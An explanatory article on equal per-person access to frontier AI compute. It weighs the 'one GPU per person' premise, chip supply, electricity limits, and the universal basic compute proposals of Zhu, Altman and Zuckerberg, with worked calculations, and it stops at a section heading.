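# Equal Per-Person Access to Frontier AI Compute: Proposals, Stability and Fiction

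## What an equal share of frontier AI compute would mean

Equal per-person access to frontier AI compute would give every person the same share of the computing power that runs the best AI models. Some people forecast it because chips keep getting faster and factories keep making more of them. Others propose it as a policy. In 2026 it became a thought experiment in GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, a writing contest open to stories and essays about life in such a world. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip on which developers train and run most large AI models.

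Entrants had to imagine that "AI frontier progress stops as of 1 September 2026". After that date the models still get "faster and cheaper", but none ever becomes superhuman or much more capable overall. Factories keep making chips, and by 2040 "there may be the equivalent of 8 billion GPUs globally", roughly one for each person alive today. Everyone has access to a frontier large language model, for which the organisers give Fable and Sol as examples. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol seventeen days later as the flagship of a family of three, at first in a limited preview.

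The unit is the "performance equivalent" of a B300, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and the organisers measure that performance on "contemporary LLMs", meaning the language models of 2026. The premise therefore specifies an amount of work rather than a number of chips. This fits the OECD's definition of AI compute as "stacks of hardware and software", quoted in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023). If by 2040 a new chip did twice the work of a B300 and better software doubled the output again, each chip would count as four performance equivalents, and two billion such chips would satisfy the premise.

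Real AI progress did not stop on the chosen date. Ten weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set record scores on a range of benchmarks (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The thought experiment is still valid, but it depends heavily on the frontier being frozen. If nobody can build a better model, nobody gains by hoarding chips to train one, and the model a farmer uses in 2040 is probably about as good as the one a bank uses. Neither is safe to assume if models keep improving.

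### Compute, models and tokens

An AI model of this type is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the parameters step by step so that its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or do a task. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a GPU does quickly because it performs many calculations at once. Compute is the general word for the capacity to do these calculations.

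Language models read and write in tokens, which are small pieces of text. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US government commission's guide for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word. A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip fetches the model parameters it needs from memory, does the arithmetic, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again. Longer answers therefore take more compute, and a token from a large model generally takes more than one from a small model. Developers charge by the million tokens, with one price for input (what the model reads) and a higher price for output.

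*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. If every person had one B300, everyone, including schoolchildren, would have about a quarter as many GPUs as that researcher.

An equal share would allow a lot of inference and very little training. NVIDIA lists the B300's peak speed as 5 quadrillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. Running continuously at that rate, one B300 would need about 63 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, a modest size by 2026 standards. A person with an equal share could use a frontier model but could not make one alone. *Democratising AI* (2023), which distinguishes several meanings of that phrase, discusses access to compute in terms of who can develop models, while the GPU World premise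 is about who can use them.

### Four things that could be equal

An equal share could mean the same number of physical chips, the same number of tokens per year, access to the same model, or the same fraction of the world's total compute. The fictional case of Lucía shows how much these differ. She is self-employed in Montevideo, where she tests small firms' websites for security holes, and she gets exactly the same share as everyone else on Earth.

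If the share is a chip, Lucía has a B300 with 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of somewhat more than 300 billion parameters. She cannot run Fable or Sol on it, because they are closed models available only through their developers' services. She can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes, the memory of five B300s, before any allowance for the text the model is working on. Five neighbours could run this near-frontier model by pooling their chips, but Lucía on her own would have to use a smaller one.

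Suppose the share is 100 million output tokens a year. Token prices in 2026 differ between models, so the value of the share depends on which model produces the tokens. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the prices for Fable 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, and Franzen gives the price for Fable 5.2. The Kimi price comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary of the release on a Korean programmers' forum.

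| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |

If Lucía's tokens work only on Kimi while other people may spend theirs on Fable 5.2, her allowance is worth $1,000 and theirs $4,000. Prices are a rough guide to usefulness, and on some work models at different prices perform almost equally well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi at 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The gap is much wider on other tests. The Korean summary has Kimi at 39.4 and a commercial model at 65.8 on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, and at 31.5 and 65.0 on a test of rebuilding whole programs. Lucía hacks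 for a living, and Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of Kimi's training data, which cut its score on the lab's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. When her competitors bid for the same contract with a better model, her allowance buys her less than it did, even though she has the same number of tokens.

Access to the same model may not fix this, because the same model can come with different safeguards. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only authorised organisations may use Mythos, which lacks those safeguards. A large security company with authorisation could have Mythos attempt attacks that Fable might refuse to attempt for Lucía. The company could also run ten thousand copies at once, because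 access to a model does not determine how much of it a person can use.

A fixed fraction of the world's compute would protect a person's relative position, because she would gain compute whenever anyone built a new data centre. If she held a single chip instead, she would fall behind as the total grew. But somebody would have to measure the world's compute and hand over part of every new installation. And if eight billion people each held an eight-billionth, none would be left for anyone else, so hospitals, armies and Anthropic would have to rent from the public.

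### How people would hold their shares

Five further choices matter, and much of the disagreement about equal compute comes down to them.

GPU World's organisers give a world total, which determines the average per person but not the distribution. If 1% of eight billion people held half of eight billion performance equivalents, they would have 50 each and everyone else would have about half of one, but the average would still be one per person. A guaranteed minimum is a much stronger condition than an average. The organisers add that everyone has access to a frontier model, but they don't say how much use that access allows.

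A share can also be a stock or a flow. A chip that a person receives once is a stock share. It wears out, newer chips outperform it, and a child born the following year has none unless someone sets one aside. A yearly allowance of tokens is a flow share, so a person who wastes this year's allowance still gets next year's. Nobody can store compute, and an hour in which a chip stands idle is lost. An issuer who lets people save unused tokens is therefore promising that chips will be available later, and can't keep that promise if too many savers use their tokens at once.

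The effect of an equal share also depends on whether holders may sell, lend or give it away. If they may, a person who has no use for AI can sell their share to pay for rent or food, and a person who needs fifty times the standard amount can buy more. Holdings may then become unequal, more so with chips than with yearly token allowances, because selling a chip is permanent, while someone who sells this year's tokens gets the same new allowance as everyone else in January. A ban on transfers keeps the shares nominally equal but leaves some of the compute unused.

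Equal shares within each country would not mean equal shares across the world. Africa controls less than 1% of the world's AI compute, according to a benchmarking exercise that *LLM Harms* (2025) cites, but has nearly a fifth of the world's people. An equal split among Africans would give each person about a twentieth of the world average. Public provision so far is national or regional. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the European Union turned publicly owned supercomputers into "AI Factories" for European users. The United States has a National AI Research Resource, for which the National Science Foundation funded a $35 million operations centre in September 2026, and Britain has a counterpart. The American and British schemes aim to narrow the gap between industry and other AI developers, such as academics (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial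 Intelligence*, 2024), rather than to give each resident a share.

Last, a person might keep the compute at home or hold a claim on compute in someone else's data centre. A B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and is of little use without a host server. NVIDIA sells the chip in systems of eight and in liquid-cooled racks of 72. Sharing chips in a data centre also uses them more efficiently. When many people use one copy of a model, the chip can read the model's parameters from memory once and use them to produce tokens for many users. An operator can also split a B300 into up to seven separate parts for people who need less than a whole one. Most AI developers already rent their compute from cloud companies. However, people who use someone else's data centre depend on its operator. NVIDIA's built-in encryption protects a user's data while the chip processes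 it, but it can't prevent the operator from switching the machine off.

### Plenty or rule

The phrase "one GPU per person" could describe two different worlds. In the first, compute would be so cheap that anyone who wanted a B300's worth could have it, much as people in rich countries have tap water. Nobody would enforce equality, and a company could hold a million times as much. People would be equal in the sense that each had enough, which assumes that beyond some point more compute is hardly worth having. There may well be such a point for someone who asks a chatbot questions, but it is harder to find for someone who runs agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic, for example, advertises that Fable 5 can work for days at a time and delegate to other agents.

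GPU World's premise is abundance and involves no law or treaty. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) calls universal access by default a "largely unexamined assumption" and lists existing obstacles to such access, including energy, language and tiered pricing.

If compute stays scarce, sharing it equally requires a rule and somebody to measure, distribute and police the shares. Compute suits this better than most resources do. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites the argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a handful of firms control its production. The same properties that let an authority hand out shares also let it take them back. *LLM Harms* mentions competition law scholars who want "compute quotas", modelled on caps on how much radio spectrum one company may hold. Such quotas would restrain the largest holders without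 giving Lucía any more compute.

### The main views

The organisers of GPU World expect growing supply to give everyone a frontier model around the clock, and ask what the world will be like "when (not if)" that happens. Supporters of universal basic compute, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed in several forms, would give every person a share of AI computing power to use, sell or donate. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* argues instead for a legal right of access that would also cover future generations. Others would rather give people money through universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment), or assets through universal basic capital, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines as rights to a share of capital income.

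Sceptics object to the idea for different reasons. Some doubt that equal shares would stay equal. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a mechanism that would make them unequal: compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more chips. Some think that people with equal compute would still have very unequal power, because they differ in money, skill, data and position. Others expect governments or companies to take the shares back or reduce their value. *Democratising AI* also raises a safety concern. Limits on compute are one way to keep dangerous people from building or modifying powerful models, and equal shares would give those people compute too.

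## The view that growing chip supply will give everyone enough

Compute may become so plentiful that a rule about equal shares would add little. Chips keep getting better, factories keep making more of them, and programmers keep finding ways to run the same model with less computation. If this continues for long enough, everyone will be able to afford plenty of AI.

GPU World's organisers take this view. They call humanity "GPU-poor" because billions of people have never talked to a frontier model, largely because there aren't enough chips to serve them. They say factories make only a few million suitable GPUs a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, similarly estimates that NVIDIA sold about 2.3 million B200s and B300s, its best chips at the time, between January and October 2025. At three million a year, making eight billion GPUs would take more than 2,600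 years, so the forecast depends entirely on growth in production.

### A forecast from 2017 and a manifesto from 2026

The idea is older than ChatGPT. *AI will democratize our future*, a short Axios essay from 2017, predicted that computing power worth $1 million would cost $100 by 2035, which would make AI "a leveler of the playing field". The essay was a reply to science fiction in which governments or the rich keep the best technology for themselves.

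A ten-thousandfold fall in price over 18 years means that a dollar buys about 67% more computing each year. AI chips have improved more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), they have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year. At that rate, a price of $1 million would fall to about $9,000 by 2035, which is still a large drop but leaves the price about a hundred times higher than the essay promised. In 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% because AI companies were competing for too few chips.

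Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a much longer case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He wants everyone to have superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability) in the form of a personal agent that works for them around the clock. Meta would build enough compute "for all people to use it". Billions of people would get free versions, and anyone who wanted more could buy it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most.

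His main reason for spreading AI widely is the balance of power. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. One person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but if such AIs were widespread, they would find and fix the security holes first. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

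GPU World assumes that frontier AI stops improving, but Zuckerberg expects AI to improve far beyond human level and eventually to improve itself. A lab that spends no compute on self-improving AI would fall behind. He therefore wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough compute to keep up and still devote "the significant majority" of it to what individuals want. This is a statement of intent, and nothing in the manifesto would bind the companies to it.

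The plan would give people a minimum amount of compute and a market for more, rather than an equal share. An auction gives scarce compute to the highest bidder, and how much people bid depends on how much money they have. If Lucía, the self-employed security tester from Montevideo, wants the same hour of compute as a large bank, the bank will probably get it, even if she would benefit more.

It is unclear how large the free minimum would be. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts the advertising revenue that funds Meta's compute at $59.36 billion a quarter. If Meta spent all of that on free AI for everyone on Earth, each person would get about $29 a year, enough for 2.9 million output tokens at the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Jeremy Daly, a software consultant who uses AI every day, calls the manifesto "a capital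 expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

Zuckerberg concedes that "there will always be a finite amount of compute", and uses this to reassure people about their jobs. He argues that if compute is scarce and AI can invent valuable new things, using it to replace workers would be wasteful. His argument therefore requires compute to be plentiful enough for everyone to have a superintelligent agent, but scarce enough that companies don't use it to automate ordinary work. Both could be true only if "enough for everyone" is far less than people and companies would like to use.

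### Compute per person

Epoch AI measures the world's compute in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It converts any other chip by dividing that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a B300 counts as about 2.53 H100s. Epoch acknowledges in *AI Chip Sales* that real performance can differ from the specification, and that most of the sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

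By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in total. That is 7.9 million B300 equivalents, or about one for every thousand people. An equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each person 83 seconds of one B300 per day. Installing chips takes time, and Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running by then, which would reduce the share to between 50 and 67 seconds.

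The total has grown quickly since. The computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds through 2026, the world will end the year with about 21 million B300 equivalents, or 3.7 minutes of B300 time per person per day. People would get that much only if all of the computing power went to them, and companies now use much of it to train models or to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

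The stock would have to grow 64% a year to go from 7.9 million at the end of 2025 to 8 billion at the start of 2040, roughly a thousandfold increase. It is actually growing far faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, and at that rate it would reach 8 billion in 2033.

Growing chip supply almost certainly won't give everyone enough, because the growth depends on spending that can't keep rising at its current rate. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If total investment rose at that rate until 2033, it would reach $41 trillion a year, more than a third of what the world produces now.

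Better chips would help even if spending stopped growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers also grew 2.5 times a year, from 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. However, some of the gain per chip comes from making chips bigger and more expensive. On Epoch AI's figures, a B300 does eight times the 8-bit work of an A100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2020, but costs 3.6 times as much ($43,000 against $12,000). Performance per dollar therefore improved by only about 17% a year, well below the 30% that Epoch gives as the historical rate for AI chips.

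The table shows what different assumptions imply. It starts from about 13 million B300 equivalents added in 2026 and ignores chips that wear out.

| Yearly growth in spending after 2026 | Yearly gain in work per dollar | B300 equivalents at the start of 2040 | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.6 billion | 0.08 |
| None | 30% | 1.7 billion | 0.2 |
| 16% | 30% | 8 billion | 1 |

In the last row, spending reaches nearly $7 trillion in 2039. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, that would be roughly 4% of world output, which is a large share for one industry but not absurd.

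These figures cover only hardware, but better software also counts towards the GPU World premise. In the middle row, software would have to make each chip about five times as productive by 2040, a gain of 13% a year. Peak operations per second may also understate what new chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw compute grew 2.6 times. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index behind this result, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

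So the organisers' date looks reachable even if the investment boom ends soon, provided chips and software both keep improving at a moderate rate for another fourteen years.

### Electricity

Energy looks like a harder limit. At 1,400 watts each, 8.2 billion B300s would draw 11.5 terawatts. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts, so the chips alone would need more than three times world generation. Epoch AI says servers, networks and cooling roughly double the power a data centre needs, which would bring the total to 23 terawatts, or six and a half times world generation. For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the needs of the world's AI chips in January 2026 at a little over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. By July, according to Epoch AI's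 *AI data centers*, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts.

A world with equal shares would run on newer chips than those of 2025. If AI could use a tenth of the electricity the world generates today, each person's share would have to run on 43 watts, about as much as a laptop, instead of the 2,800 watts needed with 2025 chips. Chips and software would have to do 66 times as much work per watt, a gain of 35% a year until 2040.

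Whether this is realistic depends a lot on how one measures progress. A B300 does only 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an A100, a gain of about 18% a year. If efficiency improved at that rate until 2040, one B300 equivalent per person would still take about two thirds of today's electricity.

Measurements on actual language models look much better. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports the first test of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system by the cloud company CoreWeave. The system ran the open model DeepSeek-R1 at 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt, compared with 80,000 for a system from Blackwell, the previous generation, which also includes the B300. Two improvements of that size would be more than enough, but a tenfold gain in every generation would be surprising. The test covered only one model, under conditions that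 suited the new system, and NVIDIA presented the result. The older system also used an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300.

Prices also suggest that efficiency is improving faster than the peak figures imply. Output from Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than output from Fable 5 did, although Fable 5.2 is the better model and renting GPUs became more expensive in 2026. Each chip was probably producing more tokens, though Anthropic may instead have accepted a smaller profit on each one. A gain of 35% a year therefore seems plausible, though fourteen years is a long time to sustain it.

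Efficiency gains raise everyone's share only if everyone can use them. Zuckerberg warns that an AI working on its own efficiency could "theoretically" get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. That would remove the energy problem at once, but if one AI made the discovery and kept it, it could have more effective compute than everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's chips.

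### What one share could do

A B300 needs 2.8 kilowatts, including overheads. At the Blackwell result of 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt, it would give its holder roughly 220 tokens per second. DeepSeek-R1 is too large for a single B300, so this figure is one person's share of the output of a large shared machine.

How much 220 tokens per second can do depends on the task. The blogger mithils3, in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, quotes Epoch AI's profiles of typical requests, which range from an ordinary question to one step of an agent with a very long text in its context. Reading a token takes less computation than writing one. If it takes a fifth as much, as the prices of Fable 5.2 and Kimi suggest, one B300 could handle the following.

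| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Per day with one B300 | Per day with an equal share of 2026 compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 6,000 | 800 | 9,700 | 25 |
| Agent step | 25,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 8 |
| Agent step with a very long text | 128,000 | 1,000 | 730 | 2 |

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and a model that needs more compute than DeepSeek-R1 would lower them all. Still, they show that the world's existing chips could answer 25 questions a day for every person if companies used them for nothing else.

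They also show that a conversation needs only a small share of a B300. The chip takes about nine seconds to write an 800-token answer, and a person takes about two and a half minutes to read it, so one B300 could keep about 17 people supplied with answers. Everyone on Earth could chat at the same moment with about 480 million B300 equivalents, which is fewer than the most pessimistic row of the earlier table gives for 2040. If the model needed four times as much computing, they would need about two billion. Letting everyone talk to a frontier model at any hour, as GPU World hopes, would therefore be much easier than supplying the eight billion GPUs it calls for.

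An agent that takes a step every thirty seconds, reading 25,000 tokens each time, would use nearly all of one B300. Operators can avoid much of this work by storing what the model has already read. If this avoids nine tenths of the reading, one B300 could run four such agents at once. Alderson separately calculates in *The coming AI compute crunch* that 15 gigawatts of new data centres would support about 30 million heavy users of agents, each using a million tokens a day. That is 500 watts per user, or five to six users per B300, which is close to the estimate of four agents. Alderson adds that storing text for reuse takes a lot of memory, which is also in short supply.

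So a full share would give Lucía about four tireless assistants. One could test a client's website while another wrote up the last job and two more looked for new customers. She could easily want a fifth, and a large security company could use thousands.

Demand in 2026 was not close to its limit. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the rates as roughly tenfold a year for demand and three- to fourfold for supply, but warns that the two are hard to compare. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. Demand can't outgrow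 supply like this forever, because users can't consume tokens that nobody produces. Instead, prices rise or companies impose limits, and access then depends on who can pay.

### Who gets the chips

These calculations concern an average, but chip ownership is currently very concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. By Epoch AI's count, five companies own 71% of the total.

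Goodman's main complaint in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) is that Zuckerberg talks about spreading models and agents to everyone, but those agents would all run on machines owned by a few companies, which would decide who gets how much compute. Releasing open models doesn't solve this, because people still need compute to run them. Goodman would prefer to regulate compute as the United States has long regulated other concentrated networks, for instance by requiring owners to serve all customers without discrimination. Her objection would hold even if compute were abundant, since a company with spare capacity can still refuse service or favour its own products.

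The best reply is that a similar gap in access has arisen before and turned out fairly well. In the 1990s, as the Axios essay recalls, people worried about a "digital divide" between rich and poor, and by 2017 more than five billion people had mobile phones. Manufacturers sold cheap phones to billions of people because it was profitable, without any authority allotting them. Compute could become affordable in the same way. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the computing power of one B300 chip will cost about $1,100 in 2040, the price of a good phone, although the servers, buildings and electricity would cost extra.

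The comparison with phones works well for chatbots. Most people have little use for a second phone, so manufacturers soon met rich people's demand and had to look for poorer customers. A person can likewise read only one answer at a time, and serving another billion people cheaply will probably be profitable.

It works less well for agents. A company that can profitably run a million agents will keep buying compute long after every employee has an agent. An AI developer may also earn more by using its chips than by renting them out, while phone makers never had a comparable reason to keep their phones. Zuckerberg himself says the most dangerous outcome would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Cheaper chips will therefore probably bring nearly everyone a good chatbot, but they are much less likely to leave everyone with a whole B300's worth of compute.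 In an auction like Zuckerberg's, companies with profitable work for agents would outbid most people for the remaining compute.

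## The view that every person should be granted a share of compute

In a market, nearly everyone would probably have access to a good chatbot, but companies would have most of the agents. To prevent that, a government or the AI companies could reserve some of the world's compute and give each person a share. Several people have proposed this since 2023, but their proposals differ so much in size and purpose that an argument for one often fails for another.

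### From a research allowance to a slice of GPT-7

*The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (Zhu, 2023) proposed giving everyone in the world a set amount of free compute for AI research and development. Zhu, a legal scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the largest models had come to need so much data and computation that individuals and most companies could no longer build them. Zhu also thought that open models and better compression still let a skilled person train and run a smaller model on a personal device. Universal Basic Computing Power would give people without those skills the same chance.

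Under Zhu's principles, the compute must be free, with few conditions beyond its purpose. It must come with state-of-the-art open models, datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), in a form that people without technical training can use. Everyone must also be able to access it, so it has to work on mobile phones, in local languages, and for children and old people.

Zhu doesn't say how large the set amount should be, but small experiments need very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text, so adapting a model with 7 billion parameters to 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or 84 seconds on a B300 at peak speed. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of peak speed, so the job would take about four minutes. One person's equal share of the world's compute at the end of 2026 would provide nearly that much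 every day. The proposal therefore needs fairly little compute, but it covers only research and development. Lucía could use her allowance to train a small model that spots one kind of security hole, but using it to test a client's website would probably not qualify.

Zhu expected the big cloud companies to host the scheme, partly because free users might later buy their commercial services. Zhu also asked governments to coordinate it by international agreement. Public compute has grown since then, but not in the way Zhu proposed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* finds that both the American and European programmes are far from letting their users govern them.

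Sam Altman gave his first version of this proposal on the All-In podcast in May 2024, when a host asked about the study of universal basic income he had been funding. According to the transcription in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wondered whether the future would look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income". Everybody would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. They would "own part of the productivity" instead of getting dollars.

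In Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, nobody asks Altman how giving everyone a share of compute would work. His whole answer on basic income takes about two minutes, and then a host moves on to gossip about his firing by OpenAI's board. TechSpot pointed out that he gave no further detail, and it doubted that many people would welcome compute in place of monthly cash.

Altman raised the idea again in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, again in a single sentence. He worried that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour. As a remedy, he was "open to" a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. The other remedy he suggested was simply to make AI as cheap as possible.

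The essay gives some reason to think low prices might be enough. It says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, anyone content with the best model of 2025 would hardly need a grant by 2028. But the price of the best available model has fallen much more slowly. Fable 5.2 costs only a fifth less than Fable 5 did. Someone who has to compete with users of the newest model could still be priced out every year.

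### A billion tokens each, or a trillion

Altman put numbers on the idea in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von interviewed him for episode *#599* of This Past Weekend (2025). He asked Von to imagine that the world could generate 20 quintillion (billion billion) tokens a year. Twelve quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system", and the world's eight billion people would split the other eight quintillion equally. They could sell their tokens, or pool them for something like an art project. He called it a crazy idea and maybe a bad one, but thought someone should look into it.

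He said that everybody would get a trillion tokens, but eight quintillion divided by eight billion is one billion. Giving each person a trillion would take 8 × 10^21 tokens a year, 400 times the total he had assumed for the entire world. The table shows the effect of this error, assuming that one B300 generates 220 tokens per second and that tokens cost the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro's output does now.

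| | One billion tokens per person per year | One trillion tokens per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 8 quintillion | 8,000 quintillion |
| B300s needed per person | 0.14 | 144 |
| Electricity needed, compared with world generation | 0.9 times | 900 times |
| Value per person at Kimi's price | $10,000 | $10 million |

A trillion tokens each is out of the question for the foreseeable future, though a billion each is only very ambitious. If the 21 million or so B300 equivalents that the world should have by the end of 2026 were used only to generate answers, they would produce about 0.15 quintillion tokens a year. Actual output must be well below that, because companies also use chips for training and for processing what users send. Altman's figure of 20 quintillion, which he said he was making up, is therefore at least 140 times what the world produces now.

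The world could still reach that point in the 2030s. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, capacity would pass 20 quintillion tokens in 2032. If spending stopped growing and work per dollar improved by 30% a year, capacity would reach about 12 quintillion by the start of 2040, not counting gains from software.

Electricity is again the harder problem. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* describes a later blog post in which Altman said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and suggested that people might come to see AI as a fundamental human right. Adding a gigawatt a week, it would take about 150 years to reach 20 quintillion tokens a year with machines as efficient as the Blackwell system in CoreWeave's test, or 15 years with machines that matched the Vera Rubin result.

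Even the corrected version would distribute only 40% of the tokens in equal shares and leave the rest to whoever could pay, so access would still be unequal. With the compute of late 2026, the same split would guarantee each person about ten ordinary questions a day.

Altman also didn't say which model would produce the tokens, so an issuer could switch everyone to a smaller model and still provide the promised billion tokens.

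### Why compute and not money

Altman's main reason for granting people compute is agency. He told Von that if AI did everything and people only received a dividend, it would not feel good and probably wouldn't be good for them. On the All-In podcast he said he would rather have people use AI tools to "invent the future" than have a "magic AGI in the sky" invent it for them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level.) *Three Observations* adds that many talented people lack the resources to express their talent. A person who receives compute can try something with it and spend only time.

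*On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, a critical commentary on the LessWrong forum, replies that redistributing a large share of the world's compute would not give people agency even under ideal conditions. Altman expects AI to become smarter than everyone and soon be able to do his own job. If it also becomes better than the owner at deciding what to do with a billion tokens, the owner may do little more than approve its suggestions. This is a serious problem for Altman's version, but much less so in GPU World, where the models never become superhuman and a person with a good idea still contributes something the model can't.

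Altman also wants people to have a stake that grows. He told Von that he would want an ownership share in whatever AI creates, which would compound over time, and not just a monthly cheque. A fixed number of tokens would not grow in value this way. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, a billion tokens that sell for $10,000 today will sell for $10 in three years, though the holder will still be able to do as much with them. Only a fixed fraction of the world's capacity would grow with the industry, and even its value would rise only if capacity grew faster than prices fell.

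Zhu has a different objection to cash. Critics say universal basic income could cause inflation and make people work less, and Zhu thinks free compute avoids both problems. It adds no money to the economy, and it encourages people to do something because it is worthless unless they use it. Both claims depend on how the scheme works. A government that buys the compute still spends money, and if chips are scarce, the remaining customers will pay more for them. The argument about work fails if people may sell their shares, as Altman's version allows, because sellers get money without working.

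The argument for giving people compute instead of money is stronger while chips are scarce. If a government gives everyone $100 to spend on tokens, the supply of chips doesn't grow, so most of the money goes into higher prices and banks still outbid individuals. A reserved share guarantees people a set amount of compute whatever the price, even if AI companies stop selling access to their best models. But it takes that compute away from whoever would otherwise have used it, which may include hospitals and research labs as well as banks.

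Altman has become less definite. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him on what happens when people can no longer "outwork a GPU" in many jobs: "I don't think anyone knows what to do." A month later he told The Atlantic's chief executive that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once did. AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, which reposts Business Insider's account of the interview, reports that he prefers collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

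Little of this was new, although press coverage treated it as a change of mind. He had told Von nine months earlier that he preferred ownership to cheques, and *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) had already proposed taxing companies and land to share the wealth from AI. The difference was that compute was now only one option on a list. According to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* (Weeks), OpenAI's policy paper of the same month kept both ideas, calling for a public wealth fund and a "Right to AI" comparable to access to electricity and the internet. By June, US political debate was about equity, with President Trump planning to discuss public stakes with AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders asking for half (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

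### The tenant and the taqueria

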